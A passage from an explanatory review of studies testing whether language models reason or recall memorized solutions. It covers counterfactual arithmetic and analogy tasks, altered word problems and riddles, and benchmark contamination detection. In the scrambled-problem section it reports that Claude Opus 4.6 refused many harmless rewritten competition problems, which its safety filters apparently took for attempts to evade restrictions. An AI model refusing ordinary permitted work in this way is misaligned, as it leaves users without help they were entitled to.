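| Locating objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% | 87–99% |
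| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Five altered tunings | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% | 100% |
| Recalling notes of melodies | C major | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Usual rule | One altered rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of every task, usually by a wide margin, even though it usually passed the comprehension check. On the changed chess task, half of the openings were legal, and GPT-4 scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

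The gap was smaller when the changed condition was more common. When GPT-4 answered at once, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these appear more often in text than bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", a popular tuning that lowers one string.

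PaLM 2 located objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%) than in the supposed default condition (84%). In that default, the vertical coordinate increased downward, as it does in many image-processing programs, but in some popular plotting programs it increases upward. The default for a model depends on its training text, which the researchers could not inspect.

The logic task shows the influence of belief in another way. The earlier finding that believable conclusions sway judgments came mostly from short syllogisms. Wu and colleagues used 1,204 longer, unmodified problems from the FOLIO dataset. They asked each model which premises and conclusions it took to be true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depended on the number of premises, the shares the model took to be true, false and uncertain, and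 whether the correct verdict matched the model's belief about the conclusion.

All four models were more accurate when more premises were true and when the right verdict matched their belief about the conclusion, and less accurate when more premises were false or uncertain. Most of these effects were statistically significant. If a model relied on logic alone, the features that concern belief would have coefficients of zero. The effects are only correlations, though, and problems with uncertain premises might be harder for other reasons.

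GPT-4's scores in unusual bases rose considerably when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt:

| Base | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 44.0% | 68.4% | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 83.5% | 88.7% |

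Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16 and the gains were levelling off. But the gap in base 9 shrank from about 60 points to about 12, which is hard to explain if GPT-4 could add only in base 10. Base 9 has 81 ordered pairs of digits, and the sixteen two-digit sums given as examples contain at most 32 of them. GPT-4 must have worked out many of the others itself, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing it how to set out the calculation.

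Scores on the two versions of a task also tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums, and in base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%. In SET, giving one card as a hint instead of two lowered GPT-4's score from 100% to 24% under the default rule and from 61% to 6% under the changed rule. Models that scored higher under the default rules usually scored higher under the changed rules too. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some ability carries over between conditions, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

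They also suggest that the slower decline in base 10 is a sign of memorization, since longer sums would be no harder for a model that had stored the answers. This argument is weaker, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and the training text probably contains sums for only a small share of them. A procedure that makes more mistakes per column would also produce a steeper decline. If a model gets each column right 62% of the time, it will get about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, which is very close to GPT-4's scores in base 9. In the other bases, accuracy fell faster than this calculation predicts.

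### Partial repeats on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of all eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Some researchers have repeated parts of the design, mostly the arithmetic.

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a small experiment with number problems in different bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every problem, even when random word fragments replaced the original letters.

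Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, gave Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems to GPT-5 and six other models, but split the task into stages. The first stage resembles a comprehension check more than a test of addition, because the model had to identify the quantities involved, including the one that the question changes. GPT-5 scored 88 out of 100 at identifying the changed quantity, and the other models scored between 76 and 85, on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken answers.

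The most detailed newer evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They gave eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, additions and multiplications of one- to ten-digit numbers in bases 7 and 10. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per condition. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. On average, a model failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplications, the highest share among the four combinations of base and operation. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, that share rose from 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications to 74% of four-digit ones.

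So reasoning training did not remove the effect of the base in these models, at least for harder operations. But none of them was a leading commercial system, and we can't infer from their results how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### What a gap implies about the procedure

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models of 2023 relied at least partly on procedures that work only under default conditions. The gaps do not establish the much stronger claim that those models had no general procedure. A model with a reliable method for base 10 and a more error-prone method for any base would show a large gap in accuracy between base 10 and other bases, even though the second method is general.

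Some of the gap could also come from unequal difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Selecting conflict items adds to the difference, because the same two written numbers have different sums in base 9 and base 10 only if at least one column carries in base 9. Every base-9 problem therefore involved carrying, while about a quarter of randomly chosen two-digit sums in base 10 involve none.

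But difficulty cannot explain the whole pattern. When GPT-4 answered immediately, it got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including the many that involved carrying. It did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though base 8 produces longer answers, and better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and base 11 needs only one. Comparing one unusual base with another is therefore more informative than comparing either with base 10.

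A related problem is that a model may solve the changed task in two steps. Musicians asked for a note of a melody in an unfamiliar key often recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. A model could similarly convert 27 and 62 from base 9 to 25 and 56, add them in base 10, and convert 81 back to 100. This method is correct, but the extra steps create more chances for error. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on the default condition in this way may itself show that the model is overfitted to it. That seems right as a description of how the model adds, but a model that succeeds by converting to base 10 and back is still computing the answer.

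Partial familiarity distorts the test in the opposite direction. Base 9 is an old idea, and the web probably contains many upside-down drawings and transposed melodies. A model may have learned these variants separately, in which case a small gap would not show that it has a general procedure. Other changes are easy to undo. If a logic problem about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model could replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the original. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the high scores on the changed logic problems.

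A system's competence, what it is able to do, can also differ from its performance, what it does on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had to hurry, and would manage given enough time. They regard the worked examples as one way to give a model more opportunity to show its competence, and point out that a gap remained even with them.

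Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, gave small reasoning models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly reasoned straight to an answer without checking it. When the researchers made them begin with a word such as "Okay", they tended to check and revise their steps, and accuracy rose by up to 60%. The opening word contains no information about base 7, so the models must already have been able to do more than their usual answers showed.

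Repeated attempts give similar evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first try but 98% at least once in 32 tries. If it had an 8% chance of solving each problem on every try, we would expect about 93%. Its successes were therefore spread across nearly all the problems rather than limited to a few easy or familiar ones. But the model never solved a base-7 multiplication of seven or more digits. A low score on the first try can therefore mean that a model has an unreliable procedure or no workable one, and a single attempt at each problem isn't enough to tell which.

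### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The same difficulties arose in a dispute about analogies. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that, without worked examples, GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of text-based analogy about as well as people. One kind uses strings of letters. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*, because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.

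Damian Hodel and Jevin West responded in 2023 that similar problems might be on the internet. When they replaced the usual alphabet with a shuffled one, the models did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop in 2024. Both pairs argued that the models' success on ordinary analogies depended on the problems' resemblance to the training text.

The shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West used begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. Suppose *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, and the model has to change *b f z t* in the same way. The answer is *b f z n*, because *n* follows *t* in the shuffled alphabet. A model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would answer *b f z u*. Harder problems skip a letter, so that *x y l k* becomes *x y l b* and *b f z t* becomes *b f z j*.

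Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended the conclusion of their original study in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They pointed out that they had written many of their problems from scratch, including a set of number puzzles on which GPT-3 did better than people. They also argued that the shuffled alphabet tests precise counting as well as analogy. We know by heart that *u* follows *t*, but in a shuffled alphabet the solver has to find each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to count badly, so they might have understood the analogy and still given the wrong letter.

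To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code to count letter positions without being told to, and worked out the rest of the problem in words. GPT-4 did about as well as the human participants when it could use code, but significantly worse than the participants did when it couldn't, roughly as the critics had found. Of the errors it made with code, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had recorded.

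This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule of an analogy in an alphabet it had never learned. It is weaker evidence that counting caused the original failures, because the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how they answered. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought, which might have helped even without running code. Testing a version that could write out its steps but not run code would have separated the two explanations. The version with code also faced fewer problems (120 instead of 600), and the researchers repeated a question whenever it declined to answer.

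Counting is a confound if we want to know whether a model can recognize an abstract relation, because it lowers the score for an unrelated reason. But if we want to know whether the model can carry out the whole task by itself under a new alphabet, counting is part of the procedure, and GPT-4 without code failed at it. In either case, changing the conditions can require a model to compute something it had memorized. Likewise, in base 9 a model can no longer rely on well-practised facts such as 7 + 2 = 9.

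### Counterfactuals with a hidden value

Some researchers object to the word "counterfactual" for tasks like base-9 addition. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual question asks what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Answering it takes three steps: inferring unobserved facts from what did happen (abduction), making the imagined change (intervention), and working out the result (prediction). Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that tests like the one by Wu and colleagues skip the first step, because they supply all the conditions and the model only has to work out the result.

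Their own test uses short computer programs in which one value, *r*, is hidden. One program works as follows:

- If *x* is greater than 15 and *r* is less than 5, the result is *x* + *r*.
- If *x* is greater than 15 and *r* is 5 or more, the result is *r* × *x*.
- If *x* is 15 or less, the result is *r* − *x*.

Suppose the program returned −4 when *x* was 10, and we want to know what it would have returned if *x* had been 20. From *r* − 10 = −4, we infer that *r* was 6. We then change *x* to 20 and keep *r* at 6, which gives 6 × 20 = 120. In some of the programs, several values of *r* fit the observation, and the model has to give every possible result. Because a computer can run the programs, the researchers can generate many new problems and check the answers exactly.

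Comparison questions used the same programs but revealed the value of *r*, which leaves only intervention and prediction. Hiding *r* lowered the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two strong models of 2025, by 25% to 40%. The hidden version requires more work, so difficulty confounds this comparison, as it did with base 9. But the comparison does show that the trouble lies in inferring *r*, because the models could run the programs when they knew it. Some models tried every possible value of *r*, some assumed a value, and some got lost in unnecessary cases.

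Vashishtha and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on one kind of program learned a method that worked on other kinds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on simple programs with if-else branches, like the one above. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and another learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of problems on which each model found exactly the right set of answers.

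| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches (used in training) | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Programs with "while" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation helped greatly with programs like those in training, a little with programs that had several hidden values, and not at all with loops. Reinforcement learning improved performance on every type. The trained model still failed on most of the loops, but when the researchers had o4-mini grade its written reasoning, it scored high for following the three steps and low for calculating correctly. It seems to have learned a fairly general plan that it could not carry out reliably.

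### Premises that contradict stored facts

Base-9 addition requires a model to set aside a habit of calculation, but other tests require it to set aside a fact about the world while still using related facts. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) includes the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were an Italian city. To answer "Italy", a model has to ignore its knowledge that Paris is in France but use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

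In one test, GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, for which guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the premise agreed with the model's existing knowledge, GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time after a chain of thought. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was about 80%. When the premise contradicted the model's knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%.

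Some of these questions have disputable answers, however. In one, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But under this premise too much rain could still harm cacti directly, so a careful reader might answer no. The low score may therefore partly reflect unclear questions. The Eiffel Tower question, by contrast, has only one sensible answer.

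Smaller models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar weakness. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% when the problem stated a rule contrary to fact. A model with 3 billion weights fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were relying on what they had memorized.

Yamin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with further training. Training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy with contradictory premises to about 75%. To see what a model learns from such training, they took a small network that had learned an artificial set of facts and trained it further on counterfactual questions. It quickly learned to apply the stated premise, but it also applied premises that were irrelevant to the question. It had replaced the heuristic "use the stored fact" with "use the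 premise". This happened even though the training examples had included plenty of irrelevant premises.

The network did learn when to apply a premise if the researchers included counterfactual examples alongside the ordinary facts from the beginning of training, but it then learned those facts more slowly.

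## Small changes to familiar problems

Adding in base 9 instead of base 10 changes the rules for a whole type of problem. A narrower test keeps the rules but changes one detail of a single problem that probably appears many times in models' training data. If a model relies on the usual solution, it may then give a specific wrong answer, which is stronger evidence of that reliance than an ordinary mistake would be.

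### A boat that drifts

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a school problem about a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water. The river flows at 3 km/h, and the boat takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B. How long does it take to return?

1. Going downstream, the boat moves at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h.
2. In 8 hours, it covers 18 × 8 = 144 km.
3. Going upstream, it moves at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h.
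4. The return takes 144 ÷ 12 = 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat spends 8 hours *drifting* from A to B. A drifting boat moves at the speed of the river, 3 km/h, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km. The return, at 12 km/h, takes 24 ÷ 12 = 2 hours.

OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both versions. Its arithmetic was correct, but it added the boat's own speed to the current's speed even though the boat was drifting. It made the same mistake when the problem said "floating" instead of "drifting", and distinguished the two versions only when the problem used both words.

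This answer does not show whether o1 remembered a complete solution or remembered only the method and worked out the numbers again. Changing the numbers as well as the word would distinguish these cases, because applying the remembered method to the new numbers would give a new wrong answer.

The effect of recall depends on what the experimenter changes:

| Change | Correct answer | Result of recalling the old answer | Result of recalling the old method |
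|---|---|---|---|
| Names or wording | Same | Right | Right |
| An added irrelevant remark | Same | Right | Right |
| Numbers | Different | Wrong | Right |
| A condition that matters | Different | Wrong | Usually wrong |

When a change to a problem preserves the answer, a model that recognizes the problem can still succeed by recall, so success is not evidence against recall. Failure shows that the model's accuracy depends on something that doesn't affect the correct answer, but this could happen in many ways.

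When a change to a familiar problem changes the correct answer, a wrong answer is most informative if it is the answer to the original problem. Even then, the model may have detected the change and treated it as a typo.

### New names and new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, possibly because the originals were in their training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

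Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread of scores as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce the gaps they found. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, whatever the names and numbers, we would expect a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets. The drop in average score when the numbers change is better evidence that the models relied partly on familiar versions of the problems.

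Repeating a few questions many times gives a clearer result. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used the question "Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They tested GPT-4 on four versions with different small numbers, running each version 60 times with each of several prompts. Its accuracy was close to 0% on one version and close to 100% on another. With 60 attempts, chance would seldom move a score by more than 13 points in either direction.

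The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which is again *M* + 1. The models answered these control questions reliably whatever the numbers were, so they could add 1 and knew that Alice was a girl. They apparently had difficulty applying this to her brother's sisters. A general procedure for doing so should work equally well for any small numbers, so GPT-4 evidently did not use one consistently.

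Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still varied considerably between versions of the sibling problems. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, although the journal version appeared in January 2026.

### Scrambled competition problems

Changes to wording can be much more drastic than a change of names. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They used 13 reversible transformations, such as spelling each word backward, alternating the words with those of another problem, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. If a model needed instructions to recover the original problem, the prompt explained the transformation.

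Averaged over the 13 transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions.

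The drops largely reflect how well the models could unscramble the text. All of them did fairly well when the researchers replaced words and defined the replacements, but the open models often failed when the letters were scattered. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. Answers that reached the models' length limit also counted as wrong.

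High scores on this test do not rule out recall either, because a model that unscrambles a problem recovers the original wording and may recognize it. GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it could follow unfamiliar decoding instructions and still solve the problems, but not whether it solved them from scratch.

### Remarks that should make no difference

In their best-known experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues add remarks that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

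Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. However, a model that repeated the ordinary solution would have answered 190, and these models changed the solution to use the new number. If a prior was responsible, it was probably a more general one, such as the expectation that every number in a school problem has a purpose.

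Another explanation is that the models' answers reflect a reasonable pragmatic reading of the question, one based on the speaker's likely intentions as well as the literal words. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis shouldn't count.

A re-run in March 2026 tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the original style of prompt, with eight worked examples. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant remarks, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 1,000 questions, ten from each of the 100 templates. Of these remarks, 945 were usable. With all 945 included, accuracy dropped by almost as much as in the original study.

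The experimenters then had GPT-5.5 label each remark as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 irrelevant. One of the 117 was about a discount on orders of at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. A remark that it did not label irrelevant was that three of a basketball player's baskets had been found on review to be worth two points instead of three. A careful solver could reasonably change the player's total because of this.

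On the 117 remaining questions, the models' accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower with the remarks than without them, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Much of the apparent failure had therefore come from questions with debatable official answers. Newer training cannot explain GPT-4o's improvement, because the original study also tested that model.

The re-run has several limitations:

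- Its remarks were not Apple's. The similar overall drop suggests that the two sets were comparable, but Apple's may have contained fewer ambiguous remarks.
- With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way. It is probably larger in practice, because many of the questions share a template. A small real effect could easily go unnoticed.
- The auditor was itself a language model. If GPT-5.5 tends to misjudge the same remarks as the models under test, the audit would remove their real mistakes along with the unfair questions. For example, it rejected a remark that bags used to contain 8 kg last season, which most people would probably ignore when working out this season's total.

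A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the remarks, compared with 12% in the first, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends less on one auditor's judgment. But the two auditors agreed only modestly (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Opus is from the same model family as the writer of the remarks and two of the models tested. Human labels would provide a stronger check.

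Ambiguity also doesn't seem to explain all the errors in the original study, at least for two small models. In one condition, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples, each containing an irrelevant remark that the solution correctly left out. These examples should have made it clear how to treat such remarks, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

More recent evidence comes from *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026). For each template, Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three remarks, then chose by hand one that was plausible enough to distract but did not affect the answer. They also wrote neutral sentences for comparison. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, when it reasoned step by step.

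| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Neutral, without numbers | 94.1% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers as the distracting remark | 89.8% |
| Distracting remark | 78.0% |

The 17-point drop is consistent with the re-run, because Qu and Gomes selected remarks that seemed relevant, while GPT-5.5 removed any that might be relevant. The drop of about 5 points with neutral sentences is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because those sentences used the numbers only for description. This smaller drop suggests that the model sometimes used an extra number simply because it was there.

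Qu and Gomes also used activation patching to look for the failure inside the network. They took problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved with a neutral sentence but not with a distracting remark, and copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. This fully restored the probability of the right answer up to about layer 22 of 80, but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments indicated that the model chooses between these layers which operations to perform, so the remark apparently affects its plan more than its arithmetic. But a model that had good reason to take the remark seriously would also change its plan, so we can't tell from this finding whether the model misunderstood the question or read it reasonably.

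### Conditions that change the solution

The drifting boat problem comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test by Yan and colleagues with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Annotators collected simple, mostly classic puzzles and changed as few words as possible so that each puzzle needed a different solution. In another pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the solver has to work out when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

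The researchers also tested whether models were just correcting what they took to be typing errors. They added an instruction saying that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow its literal wording. The table shows results on the text problems for four models that were among the best in early 2025.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered problems with the instruction |
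|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Across all the models, the average drop was 52 points without the instruction and 47 points with it. Correcting supposed errors therefore seems to explain only part of the drop. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became too literal. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, it replied that the problem had not defined "fair".

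Problems without a solution were particularly hard. o1 recognized them as unsolvable 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 3%. When the researchers added both the instruction and an example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose to just 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognize many of these problems when the prompt indicated that a question might have no answer. Its default of treating every question as answerable is also a prior, and a sensible one for most homework problems.

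The gap overstates how much the models relied on recall. The researchers chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which guarantees high scores on the originals. The scoring also counts every wrong answer the same, whether or not it matches the original solution. The boat problem is stronger evidence of recall than the average scores, because o1 reproduced the old solution step by step.

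### Riddles without a trick

A familiar form can also suggest the wrong kind of reasoning. In one traditional riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, changes the last word to "Monday" but keeps the question of how this is possible. The changed version has no puzzle to solve, because a one-night stay that starts on Sunday ends on Monday.

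The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. The models used trick-riddle reasoning, such as a pun or an unusual reinterpretation, on 49.7% of the altered riddles. Their accuracy was 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Of their mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98% of the real riddles right but only 35% of the altered ones, and GPT-5.4 got 86% and 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% and 86%, and it seldom gave a trick answer where there was no trick. The models had to give a definite answer with a one-sentence explanation, without extended-thinking modes. The results therefore describe their immediate responses, not what they could have done after a long chain of thought.

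A pragmatic reading may again explain some of the models' errors, because someone who asks how a thing is possible usually thinks it needs explaining, but the wording evidently didn't force readers to look for a trick. The researchers gave the same riddles to 100 people, who looked for a trick on only 11.6% of the altered ones. These people answered 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly and 50.5% of the real ones, whereas the models did better on the real ones.

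However, the people and the models did not have equal knowledge of the riddles. The researchers excluded the few responses from people who already knew the riddle, while several of the models could recite many of the riddles almost word for word. People who knew a riddle by heart might also be too quick to give its original answer to the altered version. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and then test them on the altered ones.

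### Walking to the car wash

A model can also follow a common pattern of advice rather than recall a particular puzzle. The company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most recommended walking. That is usually good advice for a short trip, but here the car needs to be driven there.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes similar questions among its 100 brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on the five questions of this type, and GPT-4o got none right. The models presumably know that nobody can return a car without bringing it, so ignorance is unlikely to explain these failures. Tang suggests that they fail to use this knowledge when a short distance makes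 walking seem the obvious answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the best overall score, 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about 3 points, and it lowered scores on some types of question. The evidence on any one type is limited, though. The paper describes ten attempts per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three attempts at each of the 100 questions. If there were three, each model's score on the questions about cars and boats is based on 15 responses.

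Tang did not formally test people, so the claim that anyone would find these questions easy is an assumption, though a plausible one for the rental car. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the newest models tested, and their developers have since released stronger ones. We can't infer from the scores whether the leading models of late 2026 would still recommend walking.

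## Tests whose answers cannot have been memorized

A riddle with one changed word tests for recall only if the model has memorized the original. Researchers can also use questions that the model has never seen, so it can't have memorized the answers. But it may still have been trained on thousands of similar questions.

### Item contamination and task contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. In item contamination, the training data contain the test questions or close copies. In task contamination, the data contain many examples of the same kind of task. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the difference with school mathematics problems. A model trained on three of them may still have to solve a fourth one step by step, while a model trained on 10,000 may complete the next one by following a learned pattern, even though that exact problem is new.

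Removing copies of the test questions from the training data stops a model from recalling the answers, but the model can still use any heuristic that works on typical questions of that kind. This matters for predicting how the model will answer an unusual question, though it may not matter to someone who only wants it to solve other typical ones.

### Why contamination is hard to detect

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether that data included a given test. Most detection methods rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on.

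Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such methods on models that they had contaminated on purpose. They split each of six sets of mathematics and science questions in half and trained Qwen2.5-7B on one half, with solutions written by a stronger model, alongside ordinary training material. The contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six tests, compared with 38.4% for a model trained on the ordinary material alone. At this stage, the best method ranked a question from the training half above an unseen question 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it needs a sample of data that resembles the training set. Several simpler methods ranked the questions correctly about 73% of the time.

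Wang and colleagues then gave the model a short course of reinforcement learning on other questions, a common next step in making a reasoning model. Contamination generally became harder to detect, and harder still as this training continued. The model still benefited from having seen the test questions, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the contamination. The researchers traced the loss of detectability to a standard part of many reinforcement learning algorithms, which reweights the model's responses and caps the size of each update. When they added this part to a simpler training method, detection became harder there too.

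When the researchers trained a finished reasoning model on half of the test questions as a last step, its scores rose a great deal, but nearly every detection method did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident about the half it had not seen, because those questions resembled the ones it had trained on. The training had apparently given it practice at a type of question as well as a memory of particular ones, and a detector that looks for memorized text will miss the effect of that practice.

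These experiments used deliberate contamination and do not show that any company does this. But they mean that a detector's negative result is weak evidence that a test is clean, so researchers have tried to build tests that are clean from the start.

### New questions and generated questions

The simplest test of this kind uses questions written after the model was trained. Contestants at the International Linguistics Olympiad get phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations and have to work out the grammar. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues report in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that the official jury of the 2026 contest graded AI solutions to that year's unseen problems, and that one frontier model scored the equivalent of a gold medal. Its training data could not have included the solutions, but it may have included material about the languages and probably included problems from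 earlier years.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) point out two further weaknesses of new questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer kept training a model after its official cutoff date, and new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Musawi and Lu propose generating questions automatically instead, for example with a Caesar cipher (shift cipher). Anyone can produce an endless supply of new messages without changing the procedure or its difficulty.

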